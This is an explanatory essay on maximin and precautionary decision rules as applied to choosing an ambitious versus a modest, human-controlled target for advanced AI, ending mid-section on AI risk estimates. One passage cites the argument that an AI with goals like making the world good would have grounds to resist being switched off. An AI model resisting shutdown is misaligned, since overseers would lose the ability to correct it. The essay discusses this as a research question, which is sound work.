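# Maximin and Precautionary Reasoning in the Choice Between Eutopian and Middling AI Futures

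## The choice between an ambitious and a modest target for advanced AI

Maximin is a rule for making decisions under uncertainty: choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, however unlikely that outcome is. Precautionary principles, familiar from environmental law, call for protective measures against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved that it will occur. Both bear on what the builders of advanced AI should aim for. They could try to give it the full set of correct values, so that it produces something close to the best future humanity could have. Or they could try for something easier, such as an AI that carries out limited tasks and stays under human control, and accept a good future that may fall well short of the best one. The ambitious attempt could lead to a better future, but it may also fail in a worse way.

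AI companies already face an early version of this choice. Anthropic's "constitution" for its model Claude and OpenAI's "model spec" set out how the companies want their systems to behave. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) credit these documents with drawing attention to whether AI should be "obedient" and follow instructions except in rare cases, or "ethical" and act on a richer moral understanding of its own. That debate overlaps only partly with the one about ambitious and modest targets, since an AI could have firm ethical commitments without trying to optimise the whole future.

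### Eutopia and middling futures

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill define terms for the ambitious target in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. A *best feasible future* is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A *eutopia* has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and a *mostly-great future* has at least 50%.

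Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe a world that many people would call ideal. In *common-sense utopia*, a hundred billion very happy people are alive at any time, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. People settle conflicts by bargaining instead of war, nature on Earth has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. They think even this world might have lost most of what humanity could have achieved, possibly without anyone living there noticing. For instance, it might be tiny compared with a civilisation spread over many galaxies, or its people might have settled on a mistaken idea of what makes a life go well.

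A *middling future* is one in which humanity survives and lives well but most of the achievable value is lost. Moral views differ sharply on whether common-sense utopia belongs in that class. One participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warned against picturing low-scoring futures as barren or hollow, since the present world with all its harm and pain removed might still score only a tiny fraction of what the best future would.

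Moorhouse and MacAskill define the unit of value for these percentages by comparing gambles with certain outcomes. They set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, or 100 on the scale used here. A future is worth 30 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of eutopia and a 70% chance of extinction. Treating eutopia as worth 100 is a simplification, since a eutopia can be worth anything from 90 upwards. A future worse than extinction has a negative value. It is worth −100 if a 50/50 gamble between it and eutopia is exactly as good as extinction.

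The method has consequences that many people will find odd. Anyone who rates a wonderful-sounding future at 55 must prefer a gamble with a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction to the certainty of that future. The scale also suits only moral views that can rank every pair of prospects consistently, in the ways that standard decision theory requires. The two authors acknowledge that some reasonable views do not meet these conditions.

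This scale is also difficult to combine with maximin because it rests on the assumption that some chance of extinction is worth accepting for a good enough outcome. Someone who applied maximin even to gambles with stated odds would never accept such a chance, and so could not arrive at the number 30 this way. The numbers are best read as a measure of how good the outcomes are, and they do not settle which rule to use in choosing between options.

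### The two targets

In Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described large and small aims as two ends of a spectrum. At the ambitious end, an AI learns a person's very long-term preferences well enough to carry on if that person died tomorrow, or to rebuild the right kind of civilisation if humanity disappeared. From month to month, it might do things the person would never have thought of. At the narrow end, the AI learns only the person's current subgoals, such as scheduling an appointment.

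The **ambitious target** for advanced AI is to give it the full set of correct values, so that it brings about eutopia. One argument for this target is that survival alone may achieve fairly little. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) estimates that humanity has a more than 80% chance of surviving this century, but that the future, given survival, would have less than 10% of the best feasible value. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, removing every threat to survival would add 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%), while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (80% × 90%). These are rough personal estimates, and the estimate of the future's value depends heavily on how far a middling future falls short of eutopia. But they explain why MacAskill wants advanced AI to be "not merely corrigible" (willing to let people correct it or shut it down) but also to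 have good, reflective values.

The **modest target** is AI that does limited tasks or secures a decent future, without optimising for the best one. Max Harms defended a very pure version in an 80,000 Hours interview with Robert Wiblin. He argued that developers should train AI to defer to human control as its sole objective, with no moral values added, because a goal like making the world good gives an AI grounds for resisting anyone who tries to switch it off.

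*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* makes a more practical case for a modest target. It argues that designers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of intellectual work, don't need to specify human values precisely if they build a system that does what people mean and checks with them. They can also enlist the system's help in keeping it aligned as it becomes smarter. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* proposes an even more modest target. On its account, people could solve the problem by controlling superintelligent systems and getting the work they want out of them, even if those systems never share human values. It calls a richer aim "unnecessarily ambitious".

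The versions of the modest target share the hope that it is easier to achieve. MacAskill and Davidson suggest, for example, that developers might find it easier to instil a preference against AIs holding power than a preference for a very specific outcome. They add that some characters might be safe even if developers only partly succeed in producing them, because an AI with several independent safety traits could lack one without disaster. They offer both points as possibilities, and neither shows how large the advantage is.

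Choosing a modest target for AI need not mean giving up on eutopia. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill argues against aiming at any fixed picture of the ideal society, because past generations' utopias now look dystopian. He would aim for a waystation, a society that is on track for a near-best future even though its members do not yet know what that future looks like. People might use obedient AI to reach such a waystation and go on to eutopia from there. Anyone who finds this route plausible should put a higher value on the modest target.

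### Wide misses and near misses

Builders can fail at either target. A **wide miss** leaves AI with goals unrelated to human values. The stock example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and has no use for people, and such an outcome counts here as equal to extinction, at 0. A **near miss** is a failure in which the builders almost hit the target and the result is worse than a wide miss. Brian Tomasik gives a toy case on his website, Reducing Suffering: an AGI contains a perfect representation of human values, a single error flips the sign, and the AGI sets about minimising what it was supposed to maximise. That would be a *hyperexistential catastrophe*, an outcome worse than human extinction. (In accident prevention "near miss" means nearly the opposite, an incident in which nobody got hurt.)

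Tomasik uses "near miss" more broadly, for any alignment that is almost but not quite right, and he does not think it is obvious that near misses involve more suffering overall than wide misses. A paperclip-making AI would simulate minds in agony if that helped it make paperclips, whereas an AI with nearly human values might avoid the worst forms of pain. Assigning 0 to a wide miss is therefore also a simplification. How near misses could happen, and whether modest targets have them, are separate questions.

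### States, outcomes and probabilities

Decision theory, the study of how people choose and how they should choose, describes a decision in terms of options, states, and outcomes. An *option* is something the decision-maker can do. A *state* is a way the world might be that affects the result but is outside her control. An *outcome* is what she gets from a given option in a given state. In the umbrella example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the options are to take the umbrella or leave it at home, the states are rain and no rain, and the outcomes are ending up dry and unencumbered, dry but carrying an umbrella, or wet. The decision can be shown in a table with a row for each option, a column for each state, and an outcome in each cell.

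If the decision-maker has probabilities for the states, she can work out each option's *expected value*, the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities:

E(option) = p₁ × v₁ + p₂ × v₂ + … + pₙ × vₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first state, v₁ is the value of the option's outcome in that state, and so on. Standard theory recommends the option with the highest expected value. *Decision Theory* (Bradley, 2014) illustrates the calculation with someone going to an appointment. Walking makes her a little late whatever the traffic, which is worth −1. The bus is worth 1 in light traffic and −2 in heavy traffic. If light and heavy traffic are equally likely, the bus has an expected value of (0.5 × −2) + (0.5 × 1) = −0.5, which is higher than −1, so she should take it. She should walk if the probability of heavy traffic is above two thirds.

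Someone choosing between an ambitious and a modest target often won't know the probability of each outcome. Three conditions matter most here, although Bradley points out that writers draw the lines between them in different places. Under *risk*, she knows the probabilities, as with a fair die. Under *ambiguity*, she has a range of reasonable probabilities and cannot narrow it to one. She might think, for example, that the chance of a near miss lies between one in a thousand and one in ten. Under *ignorance*, she can list the possible outcomes but thinks any probability she gave them would be made up. The difference matters for maximin because ignoring probabilities, as maximin does, is much easier to defend under ignorance.

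### The running example

The following table puts the choice of target into this form. All its numbers are invented.

| | An attempt at either target succeeds | Only an attempt at the modest target succeeds | An attempt at either target misses widely | A near miss occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Ambitious target | 100 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Modest target | 30 | 30 | 0 | x |

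The letter x stands for the value of the modest target's own near miss. It starts at 0, which means that in the fourth state the modest attempt turns out no worse than extinction. With these probabilities the expected values are:

- Ambitious target: (0.50 × 100) + (0.30 × 0) + (0.18 × 0) + (0.02 × −100) = 48
- Modest target: (0.50 × 30) + (0.30 × 30) + (0.18 × 0) + (0.02 × 0) = 24

The near miss lowers the ambitious target's expected value by only 2 points. With everything else unchanged, the two options would be equal only if the near miss had a value of −1,300, thirteen times as far below extinction as eutopia is above it. Even if every wide miss in the table became a near miss, raising the near miss's probability to 0.20, the ambitious target would still lead by 30 to 24.

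Two assumptions in the table are questionable. One is that the ambitious attempt never succeeds where the modest one fails. The other is that the state in the fourth column does not depend causally on which target is chosen. The standard framework, which Bradley traces to the statistician Leonard Savage, requires this independence for every state, but the ways engineers go wrong presumably depend on what they are trying to build. One repair is to read the column as a fact about the world, such as an undetected flaw in training methods that would distort either attempt. Another is to split it into several columns, so that each target can have near misses that the other avoids.

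Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a similar pair of options. Their safety-focused option has a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. Their upside-focused option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. They also sketch three moral views on which the outcomes have very different values. If eutopia is the best feasible future and dystopia the worst, the expected values, on the scale where the best future is 100, are as follows.

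| Moral view | Common-sense utopia | Worst future | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value has no upper or lower limit | 0.01 | −100 | about 5 | 60 |
| Value has both limits | 80 | −100 | 77 | 60 |
| Value has an upper limit only | 80 | −1,000,000 | 77 | −99,930 |

If the worst future is bad enough, a 10% chance of it gives the upside-focused option the lower expected value, and maximin isn't needed to reject it. A special rule for worst cases makes a difference only where expected value favours the gamble, as in the running example. There the ambitious target leads by 48 to 24, but one of its possible outcomes is −100, while the modest target has no outcome worse than extinction as long as x is 0. Should the possibility of −100 decide the choice, whether its probability is 0.02 or unknown? If so, should it still do so when x is also negative?

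## How the maximin rule works

Under maximin, the possibility of −100 decides the choice of target, however unlikely it is. The rule gives each option a score equal to the value of its worst outcome:

M(option) = min(v₁, v₂, …, vₙ)

where v₁ to vₙ have the same meaning as in the formula for expected value. The option with the highest score wins, and probabilities play no part. In the running example, with x = 0, the scores are:

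- Ambitious target: min(100, 0, 0, −100) = −100
- Modest target: min(30, 30, 0, 0) = 0

Maximin therefore selects the modest target, even though its expected value is only half as high (24 against 48).

Very few changes to the table would alter this verdict. The probability of a near miss could fall from 0.02 to one in a billion, or eutopia could be worth a million instead of 100, and the comparison would still be between −100 and 0. But the verdict does depend on whether a near miss is possible at all. If the builders could rule it out and delete the fourth column, both worst outcomes would be 0 and the targets would tie. Anyone who uses maximin must therefore choose carefully which states to include, because including or omitting even a very improbable state can change the choice.

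Maximin needs far less information about value than the expected-value rule, because it uses only a ranking of the outcomes from worst to best. Someone who is sure that a near miss would be worse than extinction, but has no idea how much worse, can change the near miss's value from −100 to −1 or −1,000,000 and get the same answer. Even a person who refuses every gamble with extinction, and so can't use the value scale, can rank the outcomes.

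Maximin has some strange results because it ignores everything above the worst outcome. Suppose a third option leads to extinction in every state. Its worst outcome is 0, so maximin ranks certain extinction equal to the modest target and above the ambitious one. A refinement called *leximin* breaks ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on. Leximin ranks the modest target above certain extinction, since the modest target's third-worst outcome is 30. But it still ranks certain extinction above an ambitious attempt with a 50% chance of eutopia.

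### From Wald to Rawls

The rule comes from statistics. Sinn (1980) traces it to work that Abraham Wald published in 1945. Wald studied how statisticians should act on data when they don't know the true state of the world and have no probabilities for it. For instance, a factory inspector might test a few items from a batch and then have to decide whether to ship it without knowing its defect rate. Statisticians usually count losses instead of gains, so for them the rule is to minimise the maximum loss, and many writers call it "minimax".

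Maximin makes good sense in a game against an opponent whose gain is the player's loss. If an enemy could see which target the builders had chosen and then pick the state, the enemy would pick a near miss if they chose the ambitious target, so the builders would be right to choose the modest one. But the actual state isn't picked to hurt anyone, so a defence of maximin needs some other reason for planning as if the worst state will occur.

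According to Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), maximin and related rules were the prevailing view of choice under uncertainty from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s. Theorists then realised that these rules often recommend unacceptable decisions, and most moved to the Bayesian approach, in which a person assigns her own probabilities to the possible states of the world and maximises expected value.

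Maximin became famous outside statistics through political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) imagines people choosing the principles of their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*. They do not know their class, talents, idea of a good life or even how averse they are to risk. Someone who applied maximin behind the veil would judge every society as if she were sure to be its worst-off member. That reasoning leads to Rawls's *difference principle*, which ranks social arrangements by how well the worst-off do under them.

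Rawls (1974) later warned in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* that maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and he offered reasons for the standard that do not depend on the rule. Only the rule bears on the choice between targets for AI. Someone can think that a fair society puts its worst-off members first and still accept a small risk of a terrible future for a large chance of an excellent one.

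### Other rules for choosing without probabilities

Several alternatives to maximin also require no information about probabilities. The best-known ones also select the modest target in the running example, but their results are easier to change.

*Minimax regret*, which Sinn credits to Niehans (1948) and Savage (1951), is the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's *regret* in a given state is how far it falls short of the best option available in that state. The regrets in the running example are as follows:

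| | An attempt at either target succeeds | Only an attempt at the modest target succeeds | An attempt at either target misses widely | A near miss occurs | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious target | 0 | 30 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Modest target | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |

With the modest target, the builders' largest possible regret is 70, from missing a eutopia that was within reach. With the ambitious target, it is 100, from the near miss, so the rule selects the modest target. Unlike in maximin, the sizes of these numbers matter. If a near miss were worth −60, the largest regret would be 60 for the ambitious target and 70 for the modest one, and the rule would select the ambitious target.

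Minimax regret can also change its ranking of two options when a third becomes available. Suppose the near miss is still worth −60, but the builders can also postpone advanced AI, which is worth 15 in every state. Postponement is now the best option if a near miss occurs, so the ambitious target's largest regret rises to 75. The modest target's largest regret stays at 70, and postponement's is 85. The rule now selects the modest target over the ambitious one only because postponement, which it also rejects, became available.

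The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested taking the best outcome into account as well as the worst. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) dates his rule to a discussion paper of February 1951, about cases in which the evidence is too sparse to support probabilities. An option's score is a weighted average of its best and worst outcomes. If the worst outcome has weight w, the scores in the running example are:

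- Ambitious target: w × (−100) + (1 − w) × 100 = 100 − 200w
- Modest target: w × 0 + (1 − w) × 30 = 30 − 30w

The modest target scores higher when 170w is greater than 70, or when w is above 7/17 (about 0.41). With w = 1 the rule is the same as maximin, and with w = 0 only the best outcomes count, so the ambitious target scores higher. The weight represents how pessimistic the chooser is. Two people with the same evidence could therefore use different weights and choose different targets, and the rule would not show that either was mistaken.

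The oldest approach is to treat all the states as equally likely and then maximise expected value. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, calls this the Laplace rule. With a probability of 0.25 for each state, the ambitious target has an expected value of 0 and the modest target one of 15. But the rule's answer depends on how finely someone divides the states. If the builders split the first state in two, according to whether success comes early or late, and leave the outcomes unchanged, each of the five states has a probability of 0.2. The ambitious target then has the higher expected value, at 20 to the modest target's 18.

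### What Milnor's axioms settle

One way to choose among these rules is to ask which general conditions, or *axioms*, a good rule should meet. The mathematician Milnor (1951) compared the rules this way in *Games Against Nature*. All of them meet some basic conditions. For example, an option that is better in every state always ranks higher, and the labels given to the states don't affect the ranking. Only some of the rules meet each condition in this table.

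| Condition | Laplace rule | Maximin | Hurwicz's rule | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New options:* adding an option does not change the ranking of the old ones | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Bonus:* adding the same amount to every outcome in one state changes nothing | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| *Splitting:* dividing a state into identical states changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Coin toss:* tossing a coin between two equally good options is no worse than choosing either | Yes | Yes | Only if w = 1 | Yes |

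Maximin fails only the bonus condition here. Suppose some unrelated good fortune would add 100 to the outcome of either target in the near-miss state. The modest target would still be 100 points better than the ambitious one in that state, and the differences in the other states would not change. But both targets' worst outcomes would now be 0, so maximin would no longer favour the modest target.

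Milnor showed that certain sets of conditions are each satisfied by only one rule. Maskin (1979) restates the theorems in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*. Among rules that meet the basic conditions, the Laplace rule is the only one that meets both *new options* and *bonus*, and maximin is the only one that meets *new options*, *splitting* and *coin toss*.

The proof for maximin has two main steps. The first shows that only the best and worst outcomes can count. Suppose one option is worth −100 in one state and 100 in another, and a second option has these outcomes reversed. The two rank equally because it doesn't matter how the states are labelled. If the second state is split in two, the first option becomes (−100, 100, 100) and the second becomes (100, −100, −100). By the splitting condition, they still rank equally, so an option with two excellent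 outcomes and one terrible one is no better than an option with one excellent outcome and two terrible ones. The same reasoning works for any number of states.

The second step uses the coin toss to eliminate the best outcome. The options (−100, −100, 100) and (−100, 100, −100) rank equally. Tossing a coin between them gives expected values of (−100, 0, 0), which the coin-toss condition says is no worse than either option. Lowering the best outcome from 100 to 0 therefore hasn't made the option worse. Repeating the step lowers the best outcome to −50, then −75, and eventually arbitrarily close to −100, so only the worst outcome affects the ranking.

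The splitting condition is the one to examine if maximin seems too extreme. It requires that an attempt that ends in eutopia in ninety-nine states and a near miss in one rank equally with an attempt that ends in a near miss in ninety-nine states and eutopia in one. Most people would reject this ranking, but they would then be assuming that the ninety-nine states are together more likely than the one, which is a claim about probabilities. Milnor's theorem supports maximin only for someone who knows too little about the probabilities to make even that judgement.

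Gustafsson shows that the axioms conflict if one of the basic conditions is strengthened slightly, so that an option must rank higher whenever it is better in at least one state and no worse in any other. No rule that ranks options consistently can meet this condition together with *new options*, *splitting* and the irrelevance of labels. Maximin violates the stronger condition when it ranks the modest target and certain extinction as tied. Leximin meets it but violates *splitting*. Gustafsson concludes that every plausible rule depends on how people divide up the states. If he is right, the most influential objection to the Laplace rule is no reason to move to maximin.

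Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, found another limit of Milnor's proof, which assumes that any outcome could occur in any state. In practice, every possible outcome in one state may be worse than every possible outcome in another. For example, a firm's profits may always be lower in a recession than in a boom. Puppe and Schlag prove that a version of Milnor's theorem for maximin still holds if the ranges of possible outcomes overlap across states. Without overlap, the same axioms can even permit a rule that ignores the bad states. The outcomes listed in the running example don't overlap enough, because those in the near-miss state are −100 and 0, while those in the first state are 100 and 30. Unless other possible options would fill the gap, the theorem does not establish that maximin is the right rule for this table.

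Maskin's own results give more support to maximin. He thinks it "a bit odd" to reject probabilities while assuming that people's preferences obey axioms about gambles, as Milnor did. When he drops that assumption and only ranks the outcomes, the theorem for maximin still holds with small changes, provided there is always another outcome between any two unequal ones, but the theorems that single out Hurwicz's rule and the Laplace rule do not. Someone who can only rank the possible futures from best to worst (eutopia, a middling future, extinction, a near miss) therefore has a reason to favour maximin over those two rules.

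### Harsanyi's objection and Rawls's reply

Harsanyi thought everyday decisions were enough to refute maximin. He describes someone in New York with two job offers, a tedious and badly paid one in the same city and an excellent one in Chicago that requires an immediate flight. The worst outcome of taking the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, while the worst outcome of staying is a poor job. Under maximin, she should stay, however safe the plane is and however much she wants to go. Harsanyi adds that anyone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

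These examples illustrate why Harsanyi considers it extremely irrational to let a decision depend wholly on an unlikely event, however small its probability. In the running example, a near miss has less and less effect on expected value as its probability approaches zero. Under maximin the effect is discontinuous, because a near miss has its full effect at any probability above zero and none at zero.

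The job example rests on an assumption that Harsanyi states in passing, that the person has no chance of dying soon if she stays in New York. If she could be run over there, death would be the worst outcome of both options, and maximin would rank them equally. Setting x to 0 plays the same role in the running example, since it guarantees that the modest target has no outcome worse than extinction. Harsanyi's objection is still strong, but in many ordinary decisions the trouble with maximin may be that it gives no guidance, rather than that it forbids every risk.

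Rawls held that maximin suits only situations with certain special features, and that the choice behind the veil of ignorance has them. Mandle (2015), in *Maximin rule of choice*, quotes his view that the rule is "not, in general, a suitable guide" for choices under uncertainty. *Maximin Principle*, an encyclopedia entry, lists arguments that he and his defenders have used for using it there. One is that the stakes are very high and the choice is final. Another is that people behind the veil face uncertainty rather than risk, because they have no probabilities to work with, whereas a traveller can look up how often planes crash.

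Harsanyi agreed that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but he argued that this happens only when the option it picks has the highest expected value or close to it. When maximin and expected-value maximization differ greatly, he argued, maximin is wrong. They differ greatly in the running example with the stated probabilities, because choosing the modest target gives up half the expected value. If the builders have no such probabilities, Harsanyi would tell them to form their own.

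Whether they should is disputed even among people who accept the Bayesian approach elsewhere. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, points out that Savage, who founded the modern theory, called it "preposterous" to apply the theory outside a "small world". A small world is a situation simple enough for a person to think through in advance everything she might learn and make her judgements about it consistent. The development of advanced AI is hardly that simple. Binmore's argument weakens the claim that maximising expected value is the only rational way to choose, but it does not support maximin, which is only one of the alternatives.

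### Maxipok and the world-government case

People who worry about catastrophic outcomes sometimes follow *maxipok*, a rule that sounds like maximin but works differently. Bostrom (2012) proposed it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Following it means maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An *existential catastrophe* either wipes out Earth's intelligent life prematurely or drastically and permanently reduces what it could achieve. Bostrom offers maxipok as a rule of thumb for people who want to benefit humanity as a whole, and he distinguishes it from maximin, which he considers implausible in this setting.

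Maxipok needs the probability of an OK outcome under each option, and its choice in the running example depends on whether a middling future counts as OK. The ambitious target has a 0.50 chance of an OK outcome. If a middling future counts as OK, the modest target has a chance of 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.80, so maxipok selects it. But if the value that a middling future misses is lost for good, some people will call that an existential catastrophe too. On their view, the modest target has no chance of an OK outcome, and maxipok selects the ambitious one. Bostrom's own list of catastrophes includes futures that are "dismally and irremediably flawed", which seems too harsh a description of a world where people live well.

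The two rules also treat near misses differently. Under maxipok, a near miss and a wide miss are equally bad because both are existential catastrophes, so changing every wide miss in the table to a near miss would not change the probabilities of an OK outcome. Under maximin, the choice is settled because a near miss is worse than extinction, regardless of how likely the near miss is.

A case from MacAskill and Assadi, in *Against Maxipok*, a summary of Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), brings out something that both rules ignore. Terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with advanced bioweapons. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, which would make the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If the future without this government is worth 100 when humanity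 survives, the expected values are:

- No world government: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- World government: 1.00 × 95 = 95

Maxipok favours the world government because it raises the chance of an OK outcome from 99% to 100%. If bioterrorism is the only threat, maximin also favours it, since the worst outcome has a value of 95 with the government and 0 without it. Neither rule involves comparing the 5% loss with the 1% risk. Maximin would favour the government even if it destroyed 99% of the future's value to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. Maxipok would also favour it despite large losses, unless they were large enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

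MacAskill and Assadi think maxipok would be a good guide if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best. They doubt this, partly because different groups may divide up the resources of space and use them more or less well. The choice between an ambitious and a modest target makes sense only if they are right, since a middling future falls between these extremes.

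Forethought's paper also gives a formula that separates the two ways in which an action can improve the future:

Change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript x marks the action, and b marks the baseline. The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the future better if humanity avoids catastrophe. For the world government, the two terms are 0.01 × 100 = 1 and 1.00 × (95 − 100) = −5, for a net loss of 4.

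In the running example, with the modest target as the baseline and a middling future counted as OK, switching to the ambitious target changes the first term by (0.50 − 0.80) × 30 = −9 and the second by 0.50 × (100 − 30) = +35. The total, 26, is 2 more than the actual difference in expected value because this calculation treats every catastrophe as worth 0 and so leaves out the near miss (0.02 × −100 = −2). Someone who follows maxipok rejects the ambitious target because of the −9 and disregards the +35, while someone who follows maximin rejects it because of the near miss, and would do so even if the −2 were a millionth of its size.

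## When it is defensible to ignore probabilities

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls lists three features that make a situation suitable for maximin:

- *Unreliable probabilities:* the chooser has no probabilities for the outcomes, or only guesses that she has good reason to discount heavily.
- *Little to gain:* she cares "very little, if anything" for what she might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees her.
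- *Unacceptable outcomes:* the options she would reject have outcomes that she "can hardly accept".

Each feature weakens an objection to maximin. A chooser loses little by ignoring probabilities if her estimates of them are worthless, and little by ignoring the better outcomes if she hardly wants them. The unacceptable outcomes give her something to avoid. Harsanyi's traveller faces a choice with only the last of these features. She could die in a crash, but she knows the odds and cares a great deal about the job.

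Rawls thought the three features support maximin best when they occur together. He called maximin a rule of thumb and gave no formula for situations that have one feature fully and another only partly.

*The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) points out that Rawls could stipulate much of this. Behind the veil of ignorance, people compare two well-defined options and cannot reverse their choice. They know nothing about their chances of ending up worst off, because the thought experiment is set up that way. The builders of advanced AI can't stipulate their own ignorance, because whether they are ignorant, and of what, depends on the evidence.

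### Gardiner's core precautionary principle

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned Rawls's conditions into a principle for public policy, the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, policymakers should take precautions against the worst case when all three conditions hold. Gardiner illustrates it with two options. Option A leads to either $100 or a bullet, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely the bullet is, most people would choose B, since the extra $50 is trivial by comparison. But if A almost certainly led to the $100 and B almost certainly led to the slap, A might well be the better choice.

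Gardiner's principle counts only realistic outcomes, a restriction that maximin lacks. This deals with one of maximin's most awkward features, that the mere possibility of a near miss settles the choice of target. Under Gardiner's principle, someone who wants to reject the ambitious target because of near misses must first show that near misses are a credible threat.

Phillips-Robins (2022) objects in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* that this restriction reintroduces probabilities. A 0.01% risk of an accident might be acceptable at a nuclear power plant, while a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory might not be. Policymakers need numbers to set the right threshold for each danger, and once they have them, they might as well do an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

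The objection is good but slightly overstated. Judging whether a near miss is more or less likely than 1% takes much less knowledge than giving a probability to every state in the running example. But the threshold does have an odd effect. If it is set at 1% and the near miss has a probability of 1.1%, the near miss counts and maximin selects the modest target. At 0.9%, the builders delete the fourth state and the two targets tie, because extinction is the worst outcome of both. Yet the ambitious target's expected value differs by only a fraction of a point between the two cases. Gardiner's restriction keeps maximin's sudden change in verdict but moves it from a probability of zero to a higher one.

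### Sunstein's conditions

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is less sympathetic to the rule. As Sunstein (2020) writes in *Maximin*, it is in general "a terrible idea" for regulation, because it is likely to make people worse off. He describes four conditions under which it becomes attractive:

1. The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
2. The worst cases are highly improbable, but so bad that eliminating them may still make sense in terms of expected value.
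3. The probabilities have "fat tails", so that very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones.
4. Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. Economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*, after Frank Knight, and it is the same thing as ignorance in the sense used here.

Under conditions 1 and 2, a regulator could reach the same decision by conventional cost-benefit analysis. Neither condition applies to the running example with its stated numbers, because the near miss lowers the ambitious target's expected value by only 2 points.

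Fat tails could change that result. Phillips-Robins illustrates them with American stock prices. Between 1871 and 2021, the largest monthly fall in the S&P 500 was 26.4%. If monthly changes had followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, the largest fall would have been about 15%.

To see how a fat tail would affect the choice of target, suppose that "near miss" covers a series of outcomes with a total probability of 0.02. The mildest is worth −100, and each of the others is ten times as bad as the one before it and one fifth as likely. The mildest has a probability of 0.016 and contributes −1.6 to the ambitious target's expected value. The next four contribute −3.2, −6.4, −12.8 and −25.6. Together the five reduce the expected value from 50 to 0.4, far below the modest target's 24, although the worst of them has a probability of only about one in 39,000. If the series continues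 forever, the expected value falls without limit.

The same problem arises in climate economics, where Martin Weitzman showed that under certain assumptions a fat tail makes the expected loss infinite. Phillips-Robins replies that the loss can't be infinite, because human extinction limits how much can be lost. That reply doesn't work for near misses, which are by definition worse than extinction. So a builder who suspects a fat tail has a serious reason to avoid the ambitious target, but that reason is based on expected value and depends on how quickly the probabilities fall as the outcomes get worse.

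Sunstein also warns regulators not to overlook "miracles", technologies with a low or unknown probability of an extraordinarily high payoff. A regulator who considers only worst cases will give these up without noticing. Eutopia is a miracle in this sense for anyone who thinks we are unlikely to achieve it.

In a later paper on Knightian uncertainty, Sunstein suggests that even without probabilities, a regulator may be able to judge how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and what she would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10 and another's from −6 to 15. Maximin favours the first, but following it makes sense only if the small difference between the worst outcomes matters a great deal, for instance because lives depend on it. He thinks maximin is most sensible when the options differ greatly in their worst cases but not in their potential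 gains.

In the running example, the worst outcomes are 100 points apart (0 and −100) and the best are 70 points apart (30 and 100). Both differences are large, so Sunstein's test gives no clear answer. His remarks on AI are also mixed. He doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within fifty years is 10% or 60%, but he also says that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth.

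### How good are probabilities about AI?

Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from almost 0 to almost 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures for well-known researchers, including less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun, 20% for Yoshua Bengio and 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%.

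Part of this spread arises because some people estimate the chance of extinction alone, while others include permanent disempowerment. But experts disagree almost as much when they all answer the same question. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports 1,321 AI researchers' answers to an earlier survey question about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

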